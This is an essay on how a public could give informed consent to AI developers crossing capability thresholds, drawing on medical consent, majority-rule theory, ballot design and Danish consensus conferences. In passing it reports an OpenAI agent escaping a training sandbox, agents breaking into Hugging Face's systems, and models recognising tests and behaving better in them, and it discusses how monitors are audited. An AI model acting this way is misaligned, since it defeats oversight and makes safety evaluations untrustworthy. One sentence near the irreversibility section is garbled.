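# How a public could give informed consent to crossing AI capability thresholds

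## What it would mean for the public to consent

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that developers may not pass until they have met certain conditions, such as stronger protection against theft of the model. The companies that build the most capable AI models write most of these thresholds for themselves. Under informed public consent, the people who have to live with the result would decide whether to cross a threshold, and they would have to understand the relevant facts and be free to refuse. No country has an established procedure for asking its people such a question about AI, although several have put comparable questions about nuclear power or genetic engineering to lay panels, assemblies or the whole electorate.

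The demand reached a wide audience on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, launched its Statement on Superintelligence. Prince Harry, the media figure Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton were among the first backers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), includes the full one-sentence statement. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They would lift it only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in".

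"Buy-in" could mean a good poll number, an election win or a vote on the step itself, and the signatories do not seem to have all meant the same thing by it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures, which covers the scientific condition but not the public one. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, complained that no developer had asked humanity whether this was OK, and added that the Institute had asked, which it did through an opinion poll.

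In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI developers made a related request by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capability might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* names "society at large" as one of the parties that may need the option to buy time, but does not explain how society would exercise that option.

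Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of those signatories, went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, "democratic coordination", and coordination with authoritarian governments. "Democratic" describes the countries where the companies are based, and the companies themselves would do the coordinating, with legal help from their governments. Amodei also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. Hendrix (2026) reported the next day, in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had endorsed the call.

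Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a legitimate democratic process would have to begin with whether to build a technology at all, which is a bigger question than how to use it. Lovely asked Amodei whether any public would allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, if a citizens' assembly or a referendum decided the matter. Lovely is sure that none would. That is a guess, though half of the voters in a poll reported by Gold (2026) in *The public wants a say in AI development* thought AI was moving too fast.

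### Who decides now

Some thresholds are easy to picture, such as the one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for AI that can significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The threshold for automated research, the development that worried the employees, is harder to picture. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation.

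Anthropic's specialists draft the risk assessment. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. The board and a separate trust that helps govern the company learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals already pose much of the same risk. Each assessment must also explain whether the benefits to the world justify the risks. Two people at one company therefore make a judgment on everyone's behalf that a consenting public would make itself.

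OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes "High" capability, which could widen existing routes to severe harm, from "Critical" capability, which could open new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, an internal group of safety leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model counts as Critical if, among other things, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The evaluations had run over the previous few days, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. It paused internal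 work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and promised to test the model with government agencies and selected safety organisations. This was quick and candid by corporate standards, but it only notified the public. By the time outsiders heard of the possible crossing, the model existed and the company had chosen its response.

A company that writes its own threshold can also rewrite it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic at first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. It replaced that policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic argues at length that if careful developers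 stop and careless ones do not, the careless ones set the pace. The argument has merit, but the old threshold lasted only as long as Anthropic thought it worth keeping.

Governments have so far mostly asked AI developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and issue transparency reports, with civil penalties for violations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims, and notes that New York and Illinois have followed. The federal order that President Trump signed in June 2026 disclaims any authority to create licences or pre-approval for AI models (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening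 Cybersecurity Defenses*). But by October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the administration's unpublished framework for reviewing models a licensing system in all but name. If Conner is right, the United States does license AI models in practice, under rules the public cannot read.

### Four tests taken from medicine

Medicine has the most developed account of consent to risk. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, made voluntary consent the first condition of experiments on people. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp gave the idea much of its present shape in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). They argue that a patient fully consents by intentionally authorising a doctor to do something, with substantial understanding and without being under someone else's control. They distinguish this from consent as paperwork,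 in which a signed form satisfies a hospital's rules although the patient never authorised anything. A government or company could likewise run a public consultation without the public authorising anything. Four parts of the medical account carry over to a public: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and authorisation.

Disclosure means that whoever asks for consent provides the facts that matter, but it is hard to settle who decides which facts those are. American courts long required doctors to tell patients only what doctors customarily disclosed. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington held instead that doctors must disclose the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant. Applied to a capability threshold, this standard would require disclosing what the model can do, how it has misbehaved in testing, how far experts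 disagree about the danger, who stands to profit, and what would happen if everyone waited. Current practice is closer to the older standard. Anthropic, for instance, decides what to redact from the risk reports it publishes, on grounds that include trade secrets and public safety. The safety concern is legitimate, because a full account of how a model could help build a pathogen would be dangerous to publish. Some facts relevant to consent can therefore be shared only with a few people acting on the public's behalf.

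A doctor can check a patient's understanding by asking the patient to explain the operation back. Nobody can do that with forty million voters, and democracies do not examine voters before letting them vote. Organisers can instead give people time, balanced material and a chance to question people who disagree, then measure how much a sample of them learned. The public can still give informed consent when experts disagree. Patients in trials of new drugs agree to risks that their doctors cannot quantify, and they consent properly if they understand that nobody knows the odds. A public that took one confident estimate of the danger as settled, whether high or low, would not be giving informed consent.

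The AI race damages voluntariness more than any other part of informed consent. A patient with cancer who accepts harsh treatment because the alternative is death still consents freely, since the disease, not the doctor, made the alternative bad. Consent is less clearly free when the party asking for permission has helped to make the consequences of refusal worse. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) identifies "If we slow down, China wins" as the main argument that American companies and officials use against binding rules. People who are told that the step will happen anyway, and that refusal only decides who takes it, have little left to refuse. The argument may be true, and if it is, withholding it would fail the test of disclosure. A fair procedure would have to let people challenge the argument, and a "no" would have to change what developers do.

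"Public buy-in" falls furthest short of consent on authorisation. A person can approve of an operation, expect it or be resigned to it without having authorised it. Authorising means giving a particular party permission for a particular step. A patient who agrees to have an appendix out has not agreed to treatment for anything else the surgeon notices. Poll results therefore authorise nothing, and neither does inviting the public to improve a product. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project once asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for Anthropic's model. Lovely objects that the companies alone decide whether to use such input, and that they ask people how they would adjust the machine but never whether it should exist. Medical consent is also revocable. The Nuremberg Code lets the subject end the experiment, but a public could not call back a model that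 thieves had copied, so permission for some steps would be permanent.

Medical ethicists usually add competence to the conditions for informed consent. Public procedures handle it crudely, with an age limit, so adults decide for the children who would live longest with the outcome.

### Whether a majority can consent for everyone

Under medical consent, a patient who refuses an operation does not have it, and no public procedure can give each person the same power to refuse. A vote to cross a capability threshold binds the people who voted no, and if crossing it ends in catastrophe, they die along with the rest. The other patients on a ward could not authorise surgery on an unwilling patient by voting for it, and it is not obvious why a public should have that power just because it is larger.

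John Locke gave the classic defence of majority rule in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that people who form one political body agree to let the majority move it, because a body that waited for every member's consent could hardly act. Even if 99 people in 100 would agree to some step, the chance that everyone in a random group of 1,000 would agree is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. For a whole country, the chance is effectively zero. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, argued in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that medical consent works as an individual veto, and that collective decisions cannot be made if every member has one.

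Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), justifies majority rule by equality rather than by a founding agreement. People disagree about how to arrange the world they share, and each tends to judge it from their own position. Giving everyone an equal say openly treats them as equals, and anyone who overrides the result puts their own judgement above everyone else's. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) groups the usual justifications for democracy into three kinds: it makes the use of power legitimate, it respects people's equal standing and guards against domination, and it can produce better decisions than a few people would reach. Elected governments already impose deadly risks on such grounds when they set speed limits, since any limit above walking pace will lead to the deaths of some people who voted against it.

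A dissenter can object that Locke's argument binds only people who have joined the political body. Few people ever did so expressly, so Locke held that residents consent tacitly by staying. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that this is like saying a man carried aboard a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. A dissenter can at least move away from a speed limit, but not from a global catastrophe. A vote in one country would also leave out everyone abroad who shares the danger.

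Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) what a right against being harmed implies about being exposed to a risk of harm. Forbidding all such exposure would make ordinary life impossible, so Nozick considered allowing some risky acts if the people affected are compensated. Compensation works for a dented car and, less well, for a polluted river, but it cannot work for a harm that would leave nobody to pay or receive it.

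Irreversibility is, to my mind's eye of any losing voter, the worst part of it.

For voters who oppose crossing an AI capability threshold and lose, the worst part is irreversibility. People who lose an election accept the result partly because they can win the next one and undo it. If crossing the threshold ended in extinction or permanent loss of control, there would be no next vote, and the losing side would lack one of the main reasons to accept the result.

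Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) offers a standard between giving each person a veto and letting a bare majority decide. It starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and allows exceptions where the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic roughly meets this standard, since nearly everyone both imposes the risk and benefits from it. Crossing a capability threshold meets it in one respect, because those who vote yes risk their own lives too, unlike a town that votes to dump its waste on a neighbour. But people who face equal danger can have very unequal gains. A founder with billions in shares may stand to gain far more than a healthy twenty-year-old with no wealth.

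Refusing to cross a threshold can also harm people. Amodei writes of a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is right, a majority that votes to wait also imposes the wait on dissenters, some of whom will die before a cure arrives. But waiting leaves people exposed to illnesses they already face, while crossing adds a danger that someone has created. A public that waits can also change its mind next year. Hendrix reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US President's council of science advisers, told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. Sacks meant this as a jibe, but holding back does need much less authorisation than going ahead.

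That asymmetry suggests a higher bar for yes than for no. Jean-Jacques Rousseau proposed in *The Social Contract* (1762) that the graver a decision is, the closer the vote should come to unanimity, and that the more urgent it is, the smaller the margin may be. The decision to cross an AI threshold is grave and, if the developers are right, urgent, so his two rules conflict. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock formalised the trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Let N be the number of people whose agreement a decision needs. As N grows, the harm a person expects from other people's decisions, C(N), falls, reaching zero at unanimity, while the time and effort needed to reach agreement, D(N), rises. The best rule is the N that minimises C(N) + D(N), which need not be a simple majority. Where a wrong decision could kill everyone, C(N) stays high until N is large, which favours a supermajority.

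A supermajority requirement protects whatever happens by default. If developers may cross a capability threshold unless two-thirds of the public vote to stop them, the rule protects the developers. It protects people who object to crossing only if developers must wait until two-thirds vote to allow it.

A public vote does not mean that each person has consented. A fair vote with a high bar for approval can give a decision authority over people who opposed it, but that authority weakens as the chance of irreversible loss rises. At some level of risk, dissenters are probably right that no majority is enough. But their objection applies even more strongly to the present arrangement, in which a handful of executives impose the risk and nobody outside their companies has a vote.

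### Ways of asking

A whole electorate struggles to meet the test of understanding because, as Anthony Downs explained in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), a voter whose ballot will almost certainly not decide the result has little reason to study the question. A mini-public addresses this problem by asking a small group of ordinary people to study an issue closely and give a judgement on it. Members are usually picked by lot, a method called sortition, and organisers usually adjust the draw so that the group mirrors the population on traits such as age and education.

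A citizens' assembly lacks authorisation from the wider public, because people outside it did not choose its members and have not agreed to anything. Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that giving such groups the power to decide would mean asking everyone else to defer blindly to them. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore, a political theorist who has helped to design citizens' assemblies, proposes combining them with referendums where possible.

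Four procedures are the main candidates. In a consensus conference, which Denmark developed, a small lay panel questions experts in public and writes an agreed report. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample before and after its members read balanced material, talk in small groups and question experts, to measure how their opinions change. A citizens' assembly is a larger mini-public that meets over several sessions and votes on recommendations. A referendum puts a stated question to the whole electorate, and its result may be binding or advisory. Of the four, only a referendum lets every voter who would bear the risk vote no.

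## Turning a capability threshold into a question people can answer

None of these procedures can start until the organisers have a definite step to put to people. AI companies have begun to describe the limits they want. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They did not say what that limit should be, who would check that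 developers respected it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

The proposal says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by the same people, similarly said that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that they did not know how to design a mechanism for it. Three and a half years later, the proposal suggests a yardstick but still no mechanism. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, calls it a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That seems too harsh, since OpenAI reports that in September it halted the training and testing of its strongest models after an agent broke out of a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. But nobody could vote on the proposal as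 it stands. Someone would first have to settle what defines the threshold, which safeguards developers must have, what a yes vote lets them do, how long the permission lasts and what happens after a no vote.

### What defines the threshold

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as uncertain as predicting a coin toss.

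In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction, so a limit based on prediction would cover dangers that nobody has thought to test for. He expects more transformative abilities to appear when log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. This broad coverage makes perplexity attractive to engineers, but it is nearly useless to voters, who would be choosing a number without knowing which abilities lie on either side of it.

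Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that as a limit it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the model for doing tasks well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A developer facing a loss limit could stop pretraining just short of it and shift effort to reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

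OpenAI's published figures support Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, though they came out almost three years apart. If the public had set a pretraining limit just above GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could have made most of its progress up to late 2025 without reaching it.

Companies also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage, and each has a total loss of 69. A company that splits the passage into 100 tokens reports a loss of 0.69 per token, while one that splits it into 130 reports 0.53. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit. Dividing by the number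 of characters instead would remove this distortion, but the companies would also have to test on the same text.

Compute, the amount of calculation used in training, is probably a worse measure. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. But Mowshowitz quotes a commenter at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thinks much of the recent speed-up in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. A limit on raw compute would miss those gains.

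A threshold can instead name one dangerous ability, as OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks does. Voters can understand a question about whether a model can break into well-defended computer systems, but such a threshold covers only the danger it names. Another option, from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, is to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions and how companies allocate compute. These measures suit Kaplan's stated worry about AI improving itself without human oversight. Altman and Brockman worry about how smart AI becomes relative to people, but Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. The organisers of a public vote need to say which of these dangers they are asking about, though they do not need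 a theory of intelligence to do so.

### Safeguards, permission and refusal

Developers currently monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki expects this monitoring to get worse as models improve, and expects models to get better at recognising tests. He would therefore hold developers at the first limit until they reached a milestone such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. That is more definite than "sufficient safeguards", though somebody would still have to decide whether the successor worked.

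Under one popular plan, a company would have to convince outside auditors that a model was safe before deploying it. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would fall back on "unprincipled judgements" under heavy pressure to approve. If this is right, a public that votes yes on condition that the model is safe is in practice agreeing to any model the auditors approve.

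*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a minor forum post, proposes a condition that is easier to check. Developers would devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models scored 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The post chose a quarter by analogy with the share of nuclear plants' capital costs spent on safety. An auditor could verify how much compute a company devoted to safety, but the company could meet the target and still have an unsafe model.

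Most people first encounter an AI model when a company releases it, but a developer takes risks well before then. Thieves can steal an unreleased model or the methods for building it, and employees can use the model to build its successor. The question put to the public therefore has to specify whether a yes covers training, use inside the company or public release. In November, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and it chose the length of both delays itself.

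*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) contains the most carefully drafted rule of this kind. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact version of the model, and could then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days. The legislature would start with 10 days and might raise the wait to 90. Training could continue during the wait, because pausing it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with one incident, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the decision. Voters could object to any of these details, which is an advantage over a general promise to be careful.

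Permission also needs an end date. OpenAI's limits are meant to loosen over time, so approving the whole scheme would let someone raise them later without asking the public again. People also can't weigh a no vote unless they know what would follow. The developer might have to delete the model, lock it away or try again in a month, and its competitors might or might not face the same restriction. A ballot can offer more than two answers, as Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power did, but it needs to state the consequence of each.

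### Which parts belong to the public

Engineers can test whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the monitors catch bad behaviour. But how much risk to accept, and for what benefit, is a question of values, which engineers have no special authority to answer. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) suggests a procedure that fits this division. Someone, ideally a regulator, first decides how much risk is tolerable. That decision then helps to set capability thresholds, which companies use to make decisions because risk estimates are too unreliable to use directly.

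In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones showed how much the value question matters. In one version of his model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of human extinction, and society chooses when to stop using it. It should stop once a year of life is worth more than ten times a year's consumption. Jones starts this ratio at six, and it rises as people get richer. With the same facts about AI, the best time to stop depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. If it falls slowly, society should continue for 40 years, which makes everyone about 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it falls faster, at a rate economists also consider plausible, society should stop after about four and a half years, at a risk of about 4%.

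Pollsters have asked about this trade-off only in general terms. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% wanted developers to hold off on superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or never to build it, while only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. A poll that year by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. These results show that most respondents would give up some speed for safety. But neither poll asked them to accept or reject a stated chance of disaster, so we cannot tell whether they would accept a 4% risk or only a 0.001% risk.

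The distinction suggests using citizens' assemblies at the start and end of the process. An assembly would state in advance what society values and how much risk it will accept, and would later review whether companies and officials had kept to those terms. This role suits people who meet over several weekends and can't respond to incidents at any hour. Specialists would diagnose incidents, because that takes speed and narrow expertise and some of the information is dangerous to share. Officials would handle emergencies within limits the assembly had already set.

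It works less well where a technical finding already includes a judgement about values. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose "intolerable levels of risk" without sufficient safeguards. Developers cannot determine by measurement what is intolerable or sufficient. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgements even when deciding how much evidence is enough, because that depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

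Suppose an assembly requires monitors that miss no more than 1% of sabotage attempts. If an auditor runs 299 independent tests and the monitors miss nothing, the auditor can be 95% confident that they meet the standard. For 99% confidence, the auditor needs 459 tests without a miss. The choice between those levels is a decision about risk, because it determines how often a faulty monitor is approved. If the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, the auditor learns little about ordinary use from either set of tests.

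Incidents raise the same difficulty. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Westover cites this as evidence that developing AI at full speed is unsafe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* treats it as a reason to strengthen monitoring, alignment and security. Specialists can establish what the agents did, but that would not settle which response was right.

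An assembly also cannot set its risk tolerance just once. It would have to consult the specialists repeatedly as it decides. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI does not carry a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build the systems and how governments restrain them. He uses this to argue for building AI carefully, but it also means that people need to see the available safeguards and their drawbacks before they can say what risk is worth taking.

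### The same threshold in two questions

A question that stayed close to OpenAI's language might read:

> Should AI developers have permission to pass the first limit on superintelligence once they have shown that sufficient safeguards are in place?

People could vote yes for opposite reasons. An enthusiast might think today's safeguards are nearly sufficient, while a sceptic might think that none ever will be and that the condition therefore amounts to a ban. If yes won, the sceptics would have helped let every developer claim indefinite permission to train, use and release models beyond the limit as soon as someone accepted its safeguards.

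Here is a narrower question about the same limit, with invented details:

> Company C has built Model M, which has passed the first limit. May Company C use Model M internally for six months to help develop other AI models? Two outside auditors are 99% confident that its monitors catch at least 99 in 100 attempts at sabotage. A yes vote does not allow Company C to release Model M or to train a more capable model. If most voters say no, Company C must lock Model M away, use it only for safety tests and wait a year before asking again.

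A yes vote here authorises one company to use one model for one purpose until a fixed date. If Company C wanted to release the model in the second month, it would have to ask again. The vote would not authorise another company with weaker security to use the model.

The narrower question still needs a lot of explanation. Voters would want to know what sabotage could lead to, what the research might achieve and what competitors were doing. They might also react differently to "miss 1 in 100" than to "catch 99 in 100". Company C has already trained the model, so anyone who objected to its existence would have needed a vote before training began, when nobody could test what it would do. Voters at that stage could approve only a plan, with limits on what the company could train and a rule for stopping if the model turned out more capable than expected.

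## Consensus conferences and other lay panels on technology

In the 1980s, Denmark began asking small groups of ordinary people to judge new technologies. Its parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology in 1986 to advise it and to encourage public debate, according to Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology*. The Board adapted its best-known method, the consensus conference, from the United States, where panels of specialists had met since 1977 to assess medical technologies. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, explains that the Danes kept the conference but put lay people at its centre. They wanted to show policymakers how a new technology would fit into society, and to start an informed public debate. Neither aim involves the public giving permission. The consensus conference is a form of participatory technology assessment, in which lay people help judge a technology's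 effects before governments settle their policy.

### How a Danish conference works

The Board recruited panel members by advertising in newspapers or, later, by writing to a random selection of residents. From the people who replied, it chose 12 to 16 with a mix of ages, jobs and levels of education, leaving out anyone with a professional stake in the subject. The panel spent two weekends preparing with a facilitator. Members read a briefing paper, learned the basics and wrote the questions they wanted answered. They also had a say in choosing the experts who would answer them. The Open University describes the panel as selecting the experts, while Process Arts' *Consensus Conference*, a guide for organisers, describes it as helping to select them.

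The conference lasted two to four days and was open to the public. Experts answered the panel's questions and follow-up questions, and the audience had a turn. The panel then withdrew to write its report, often working late into the night. On the last day members read the report aloud, and the experts could correct factual errors but not change the conclusions. The Board sent the report to parliament and the press. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, records a typical case from 1993, when 13 people spent four days at the Danish parliament discussing the treatment of infertility.

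Panel members talk until they find conclusions they all accept, though their report can note a disagreement they fail to resolve. *The Danish Consensus Conference* stresses that they do not vote or bargain over the report.

### What the conferences changed

The first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. The Danish parliament afterwards decided not to fund gene technology on animals in a national research programme. In *Town Meetings on Technology* (1996), Richard Sclove, an American advocate of the method, also credited the early conferences with limits on the use of genetic tests by employers and insurers, and with a ban on irradiating any food except dry spices. Parliament might have done some of this anyway, since many Danes already disliked gene technology.

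The effect on public knowledge is harder to establish. Sclove cited a 1991 European Commission study that found Danes better informed about biotechnology than other Europeans. But the Board had also subsidised more than 600 local debates on the subject, which probably reached far more people than a report by 15 panellists. For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (1998), Joss surveyed and interviewed members of parliament and polled the public on whether they had heard of the conferences. Joss concluded that participation can support policymaking but should not replace it.

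Panellists could challenge experts effectively, at least on questions of value. *Experts on public trial* (Blok 2007) examines a 2003 conference on whether governments should use environmental economics, which puts a price on things like clean air. The economists made a poor impression on the panel because they would not examine the values built into their methods. Panels were more vulnerable on questions of fact. At a conference on gene therapy in September 1995, experts cited Danish law and told the panel that patents could not cover medical treatments. But that March, the US patent office had granted a broad patent on a form of gene therapy that alters a patient's cells outside the body. The experts' answer was accurate for Denmark but gave the panel a poor picture of the industry.

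The method spread widely but lost much of its influence outside Denmark. In November 1994 the Science Museum in London held a conference on plant biotechnology with 16 panellists, funded by a public research council that also funded biotechnology. The panel gave the technology qualified support and asked for clear labelling of modified food. The organisers had followed the Danish steps closely, but no minister or parliament had asked for the report or had to respond to it. Genetically modified food still caused a national row in Britain a few years later.

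Dryzek and Tucker, in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compared conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States. They found that Danish politicians made the panel part of ordinary policymaking, French officials used theirs to manage a controversy, and the American panel was one of many outside groups lobbying government. Danish organisers could also rely on an old national idea of the common good, so people expected a mixed group to find one. Copying only the conference timetable does not give another country this expectation or the link to policymaking.

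### Larger forums in the United States and worldwide

Researchers at Arizona State University and North Carolina State University tried to adapt the method to a large country in March 2008. Their National Citizens' Technology Forum asked 74 people at six sites about human enhancement, meaning the use of nanotechnology, biotechnology and related fields to make people stronger, smarter or longer-lived. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008) describe the design in *National Citizens' Technology Forum*. Participants read a 61-page briefing, met locally for a weekend, joined nine two-hour online sessions with experts and the other sites, and met locally again to write their site's report. Each participant received $500. The sites recruited through advertisements, and participants were somewhat more liberal and better educated than the country as a whole.

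All six reports raised concerns about whether regulation would work, and five called for funding the treatment of disease before the enhancement of healthy people. The share of participants who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82% before the forum to 66% afterwards, even though the share who thought most scientists were confident about the benefits rose from 92% to 96% over the same month. This counts against the fear that lay people simply absorb experts' confidence, but the sample was small, and the drop amounts to about a dozen people.

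The forum had almost no way to influence policy. Organisers told recruits that it aimed to produce recommendations for policymakers, but *The U.S. National Citizens’ Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* notes that the results had no formal link to any policymaker's decision.

In September 2009 the Danish Board coordinated World Wide Views on Global Warming, in which about 4,000 people in 38 countries met on the same day. Organizers aimed for about 100 participants at each site. Participants read the same booklet, watched the same films, talked at small tables and voted on the same multiple-choice questions, so the Board could compare results between countries directly. About nine in ten wanted governments to reach a climate deal urgently. The UN summit in Copenhagen that December ended without binding limits on emissions.

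This format suits a global risk better than a national panel does, because it would also give people in countries without an AI industry a voice on a capability threshold. But it lacked what made the Danish panels independent. Participants had one day, and they could not write the questions, choose the experts or cross-examine anyone.

### The Cambridge board

In 1976, a lay board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, came much closer than any of these panels to deciding whether scientists could go ahead with dangerous work. The work used recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining DNA from different organisms, often inside the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some biologists feared that a modified organism might escape and cause disease. Leading researchers had deferred the riskiest experiments in 1974, and scientists met at Asilomar in California the next year to work out safety rules. The National Institutes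 of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, turned these into guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from P1 to the most secure, P4.

When Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, it advertised a public meeting on the plan in the classified section of a local paper without mentioning recombinant DNA, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025). The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan months later from a cover story in a local weekly newspaper, headed "Biohazards at Harvard".

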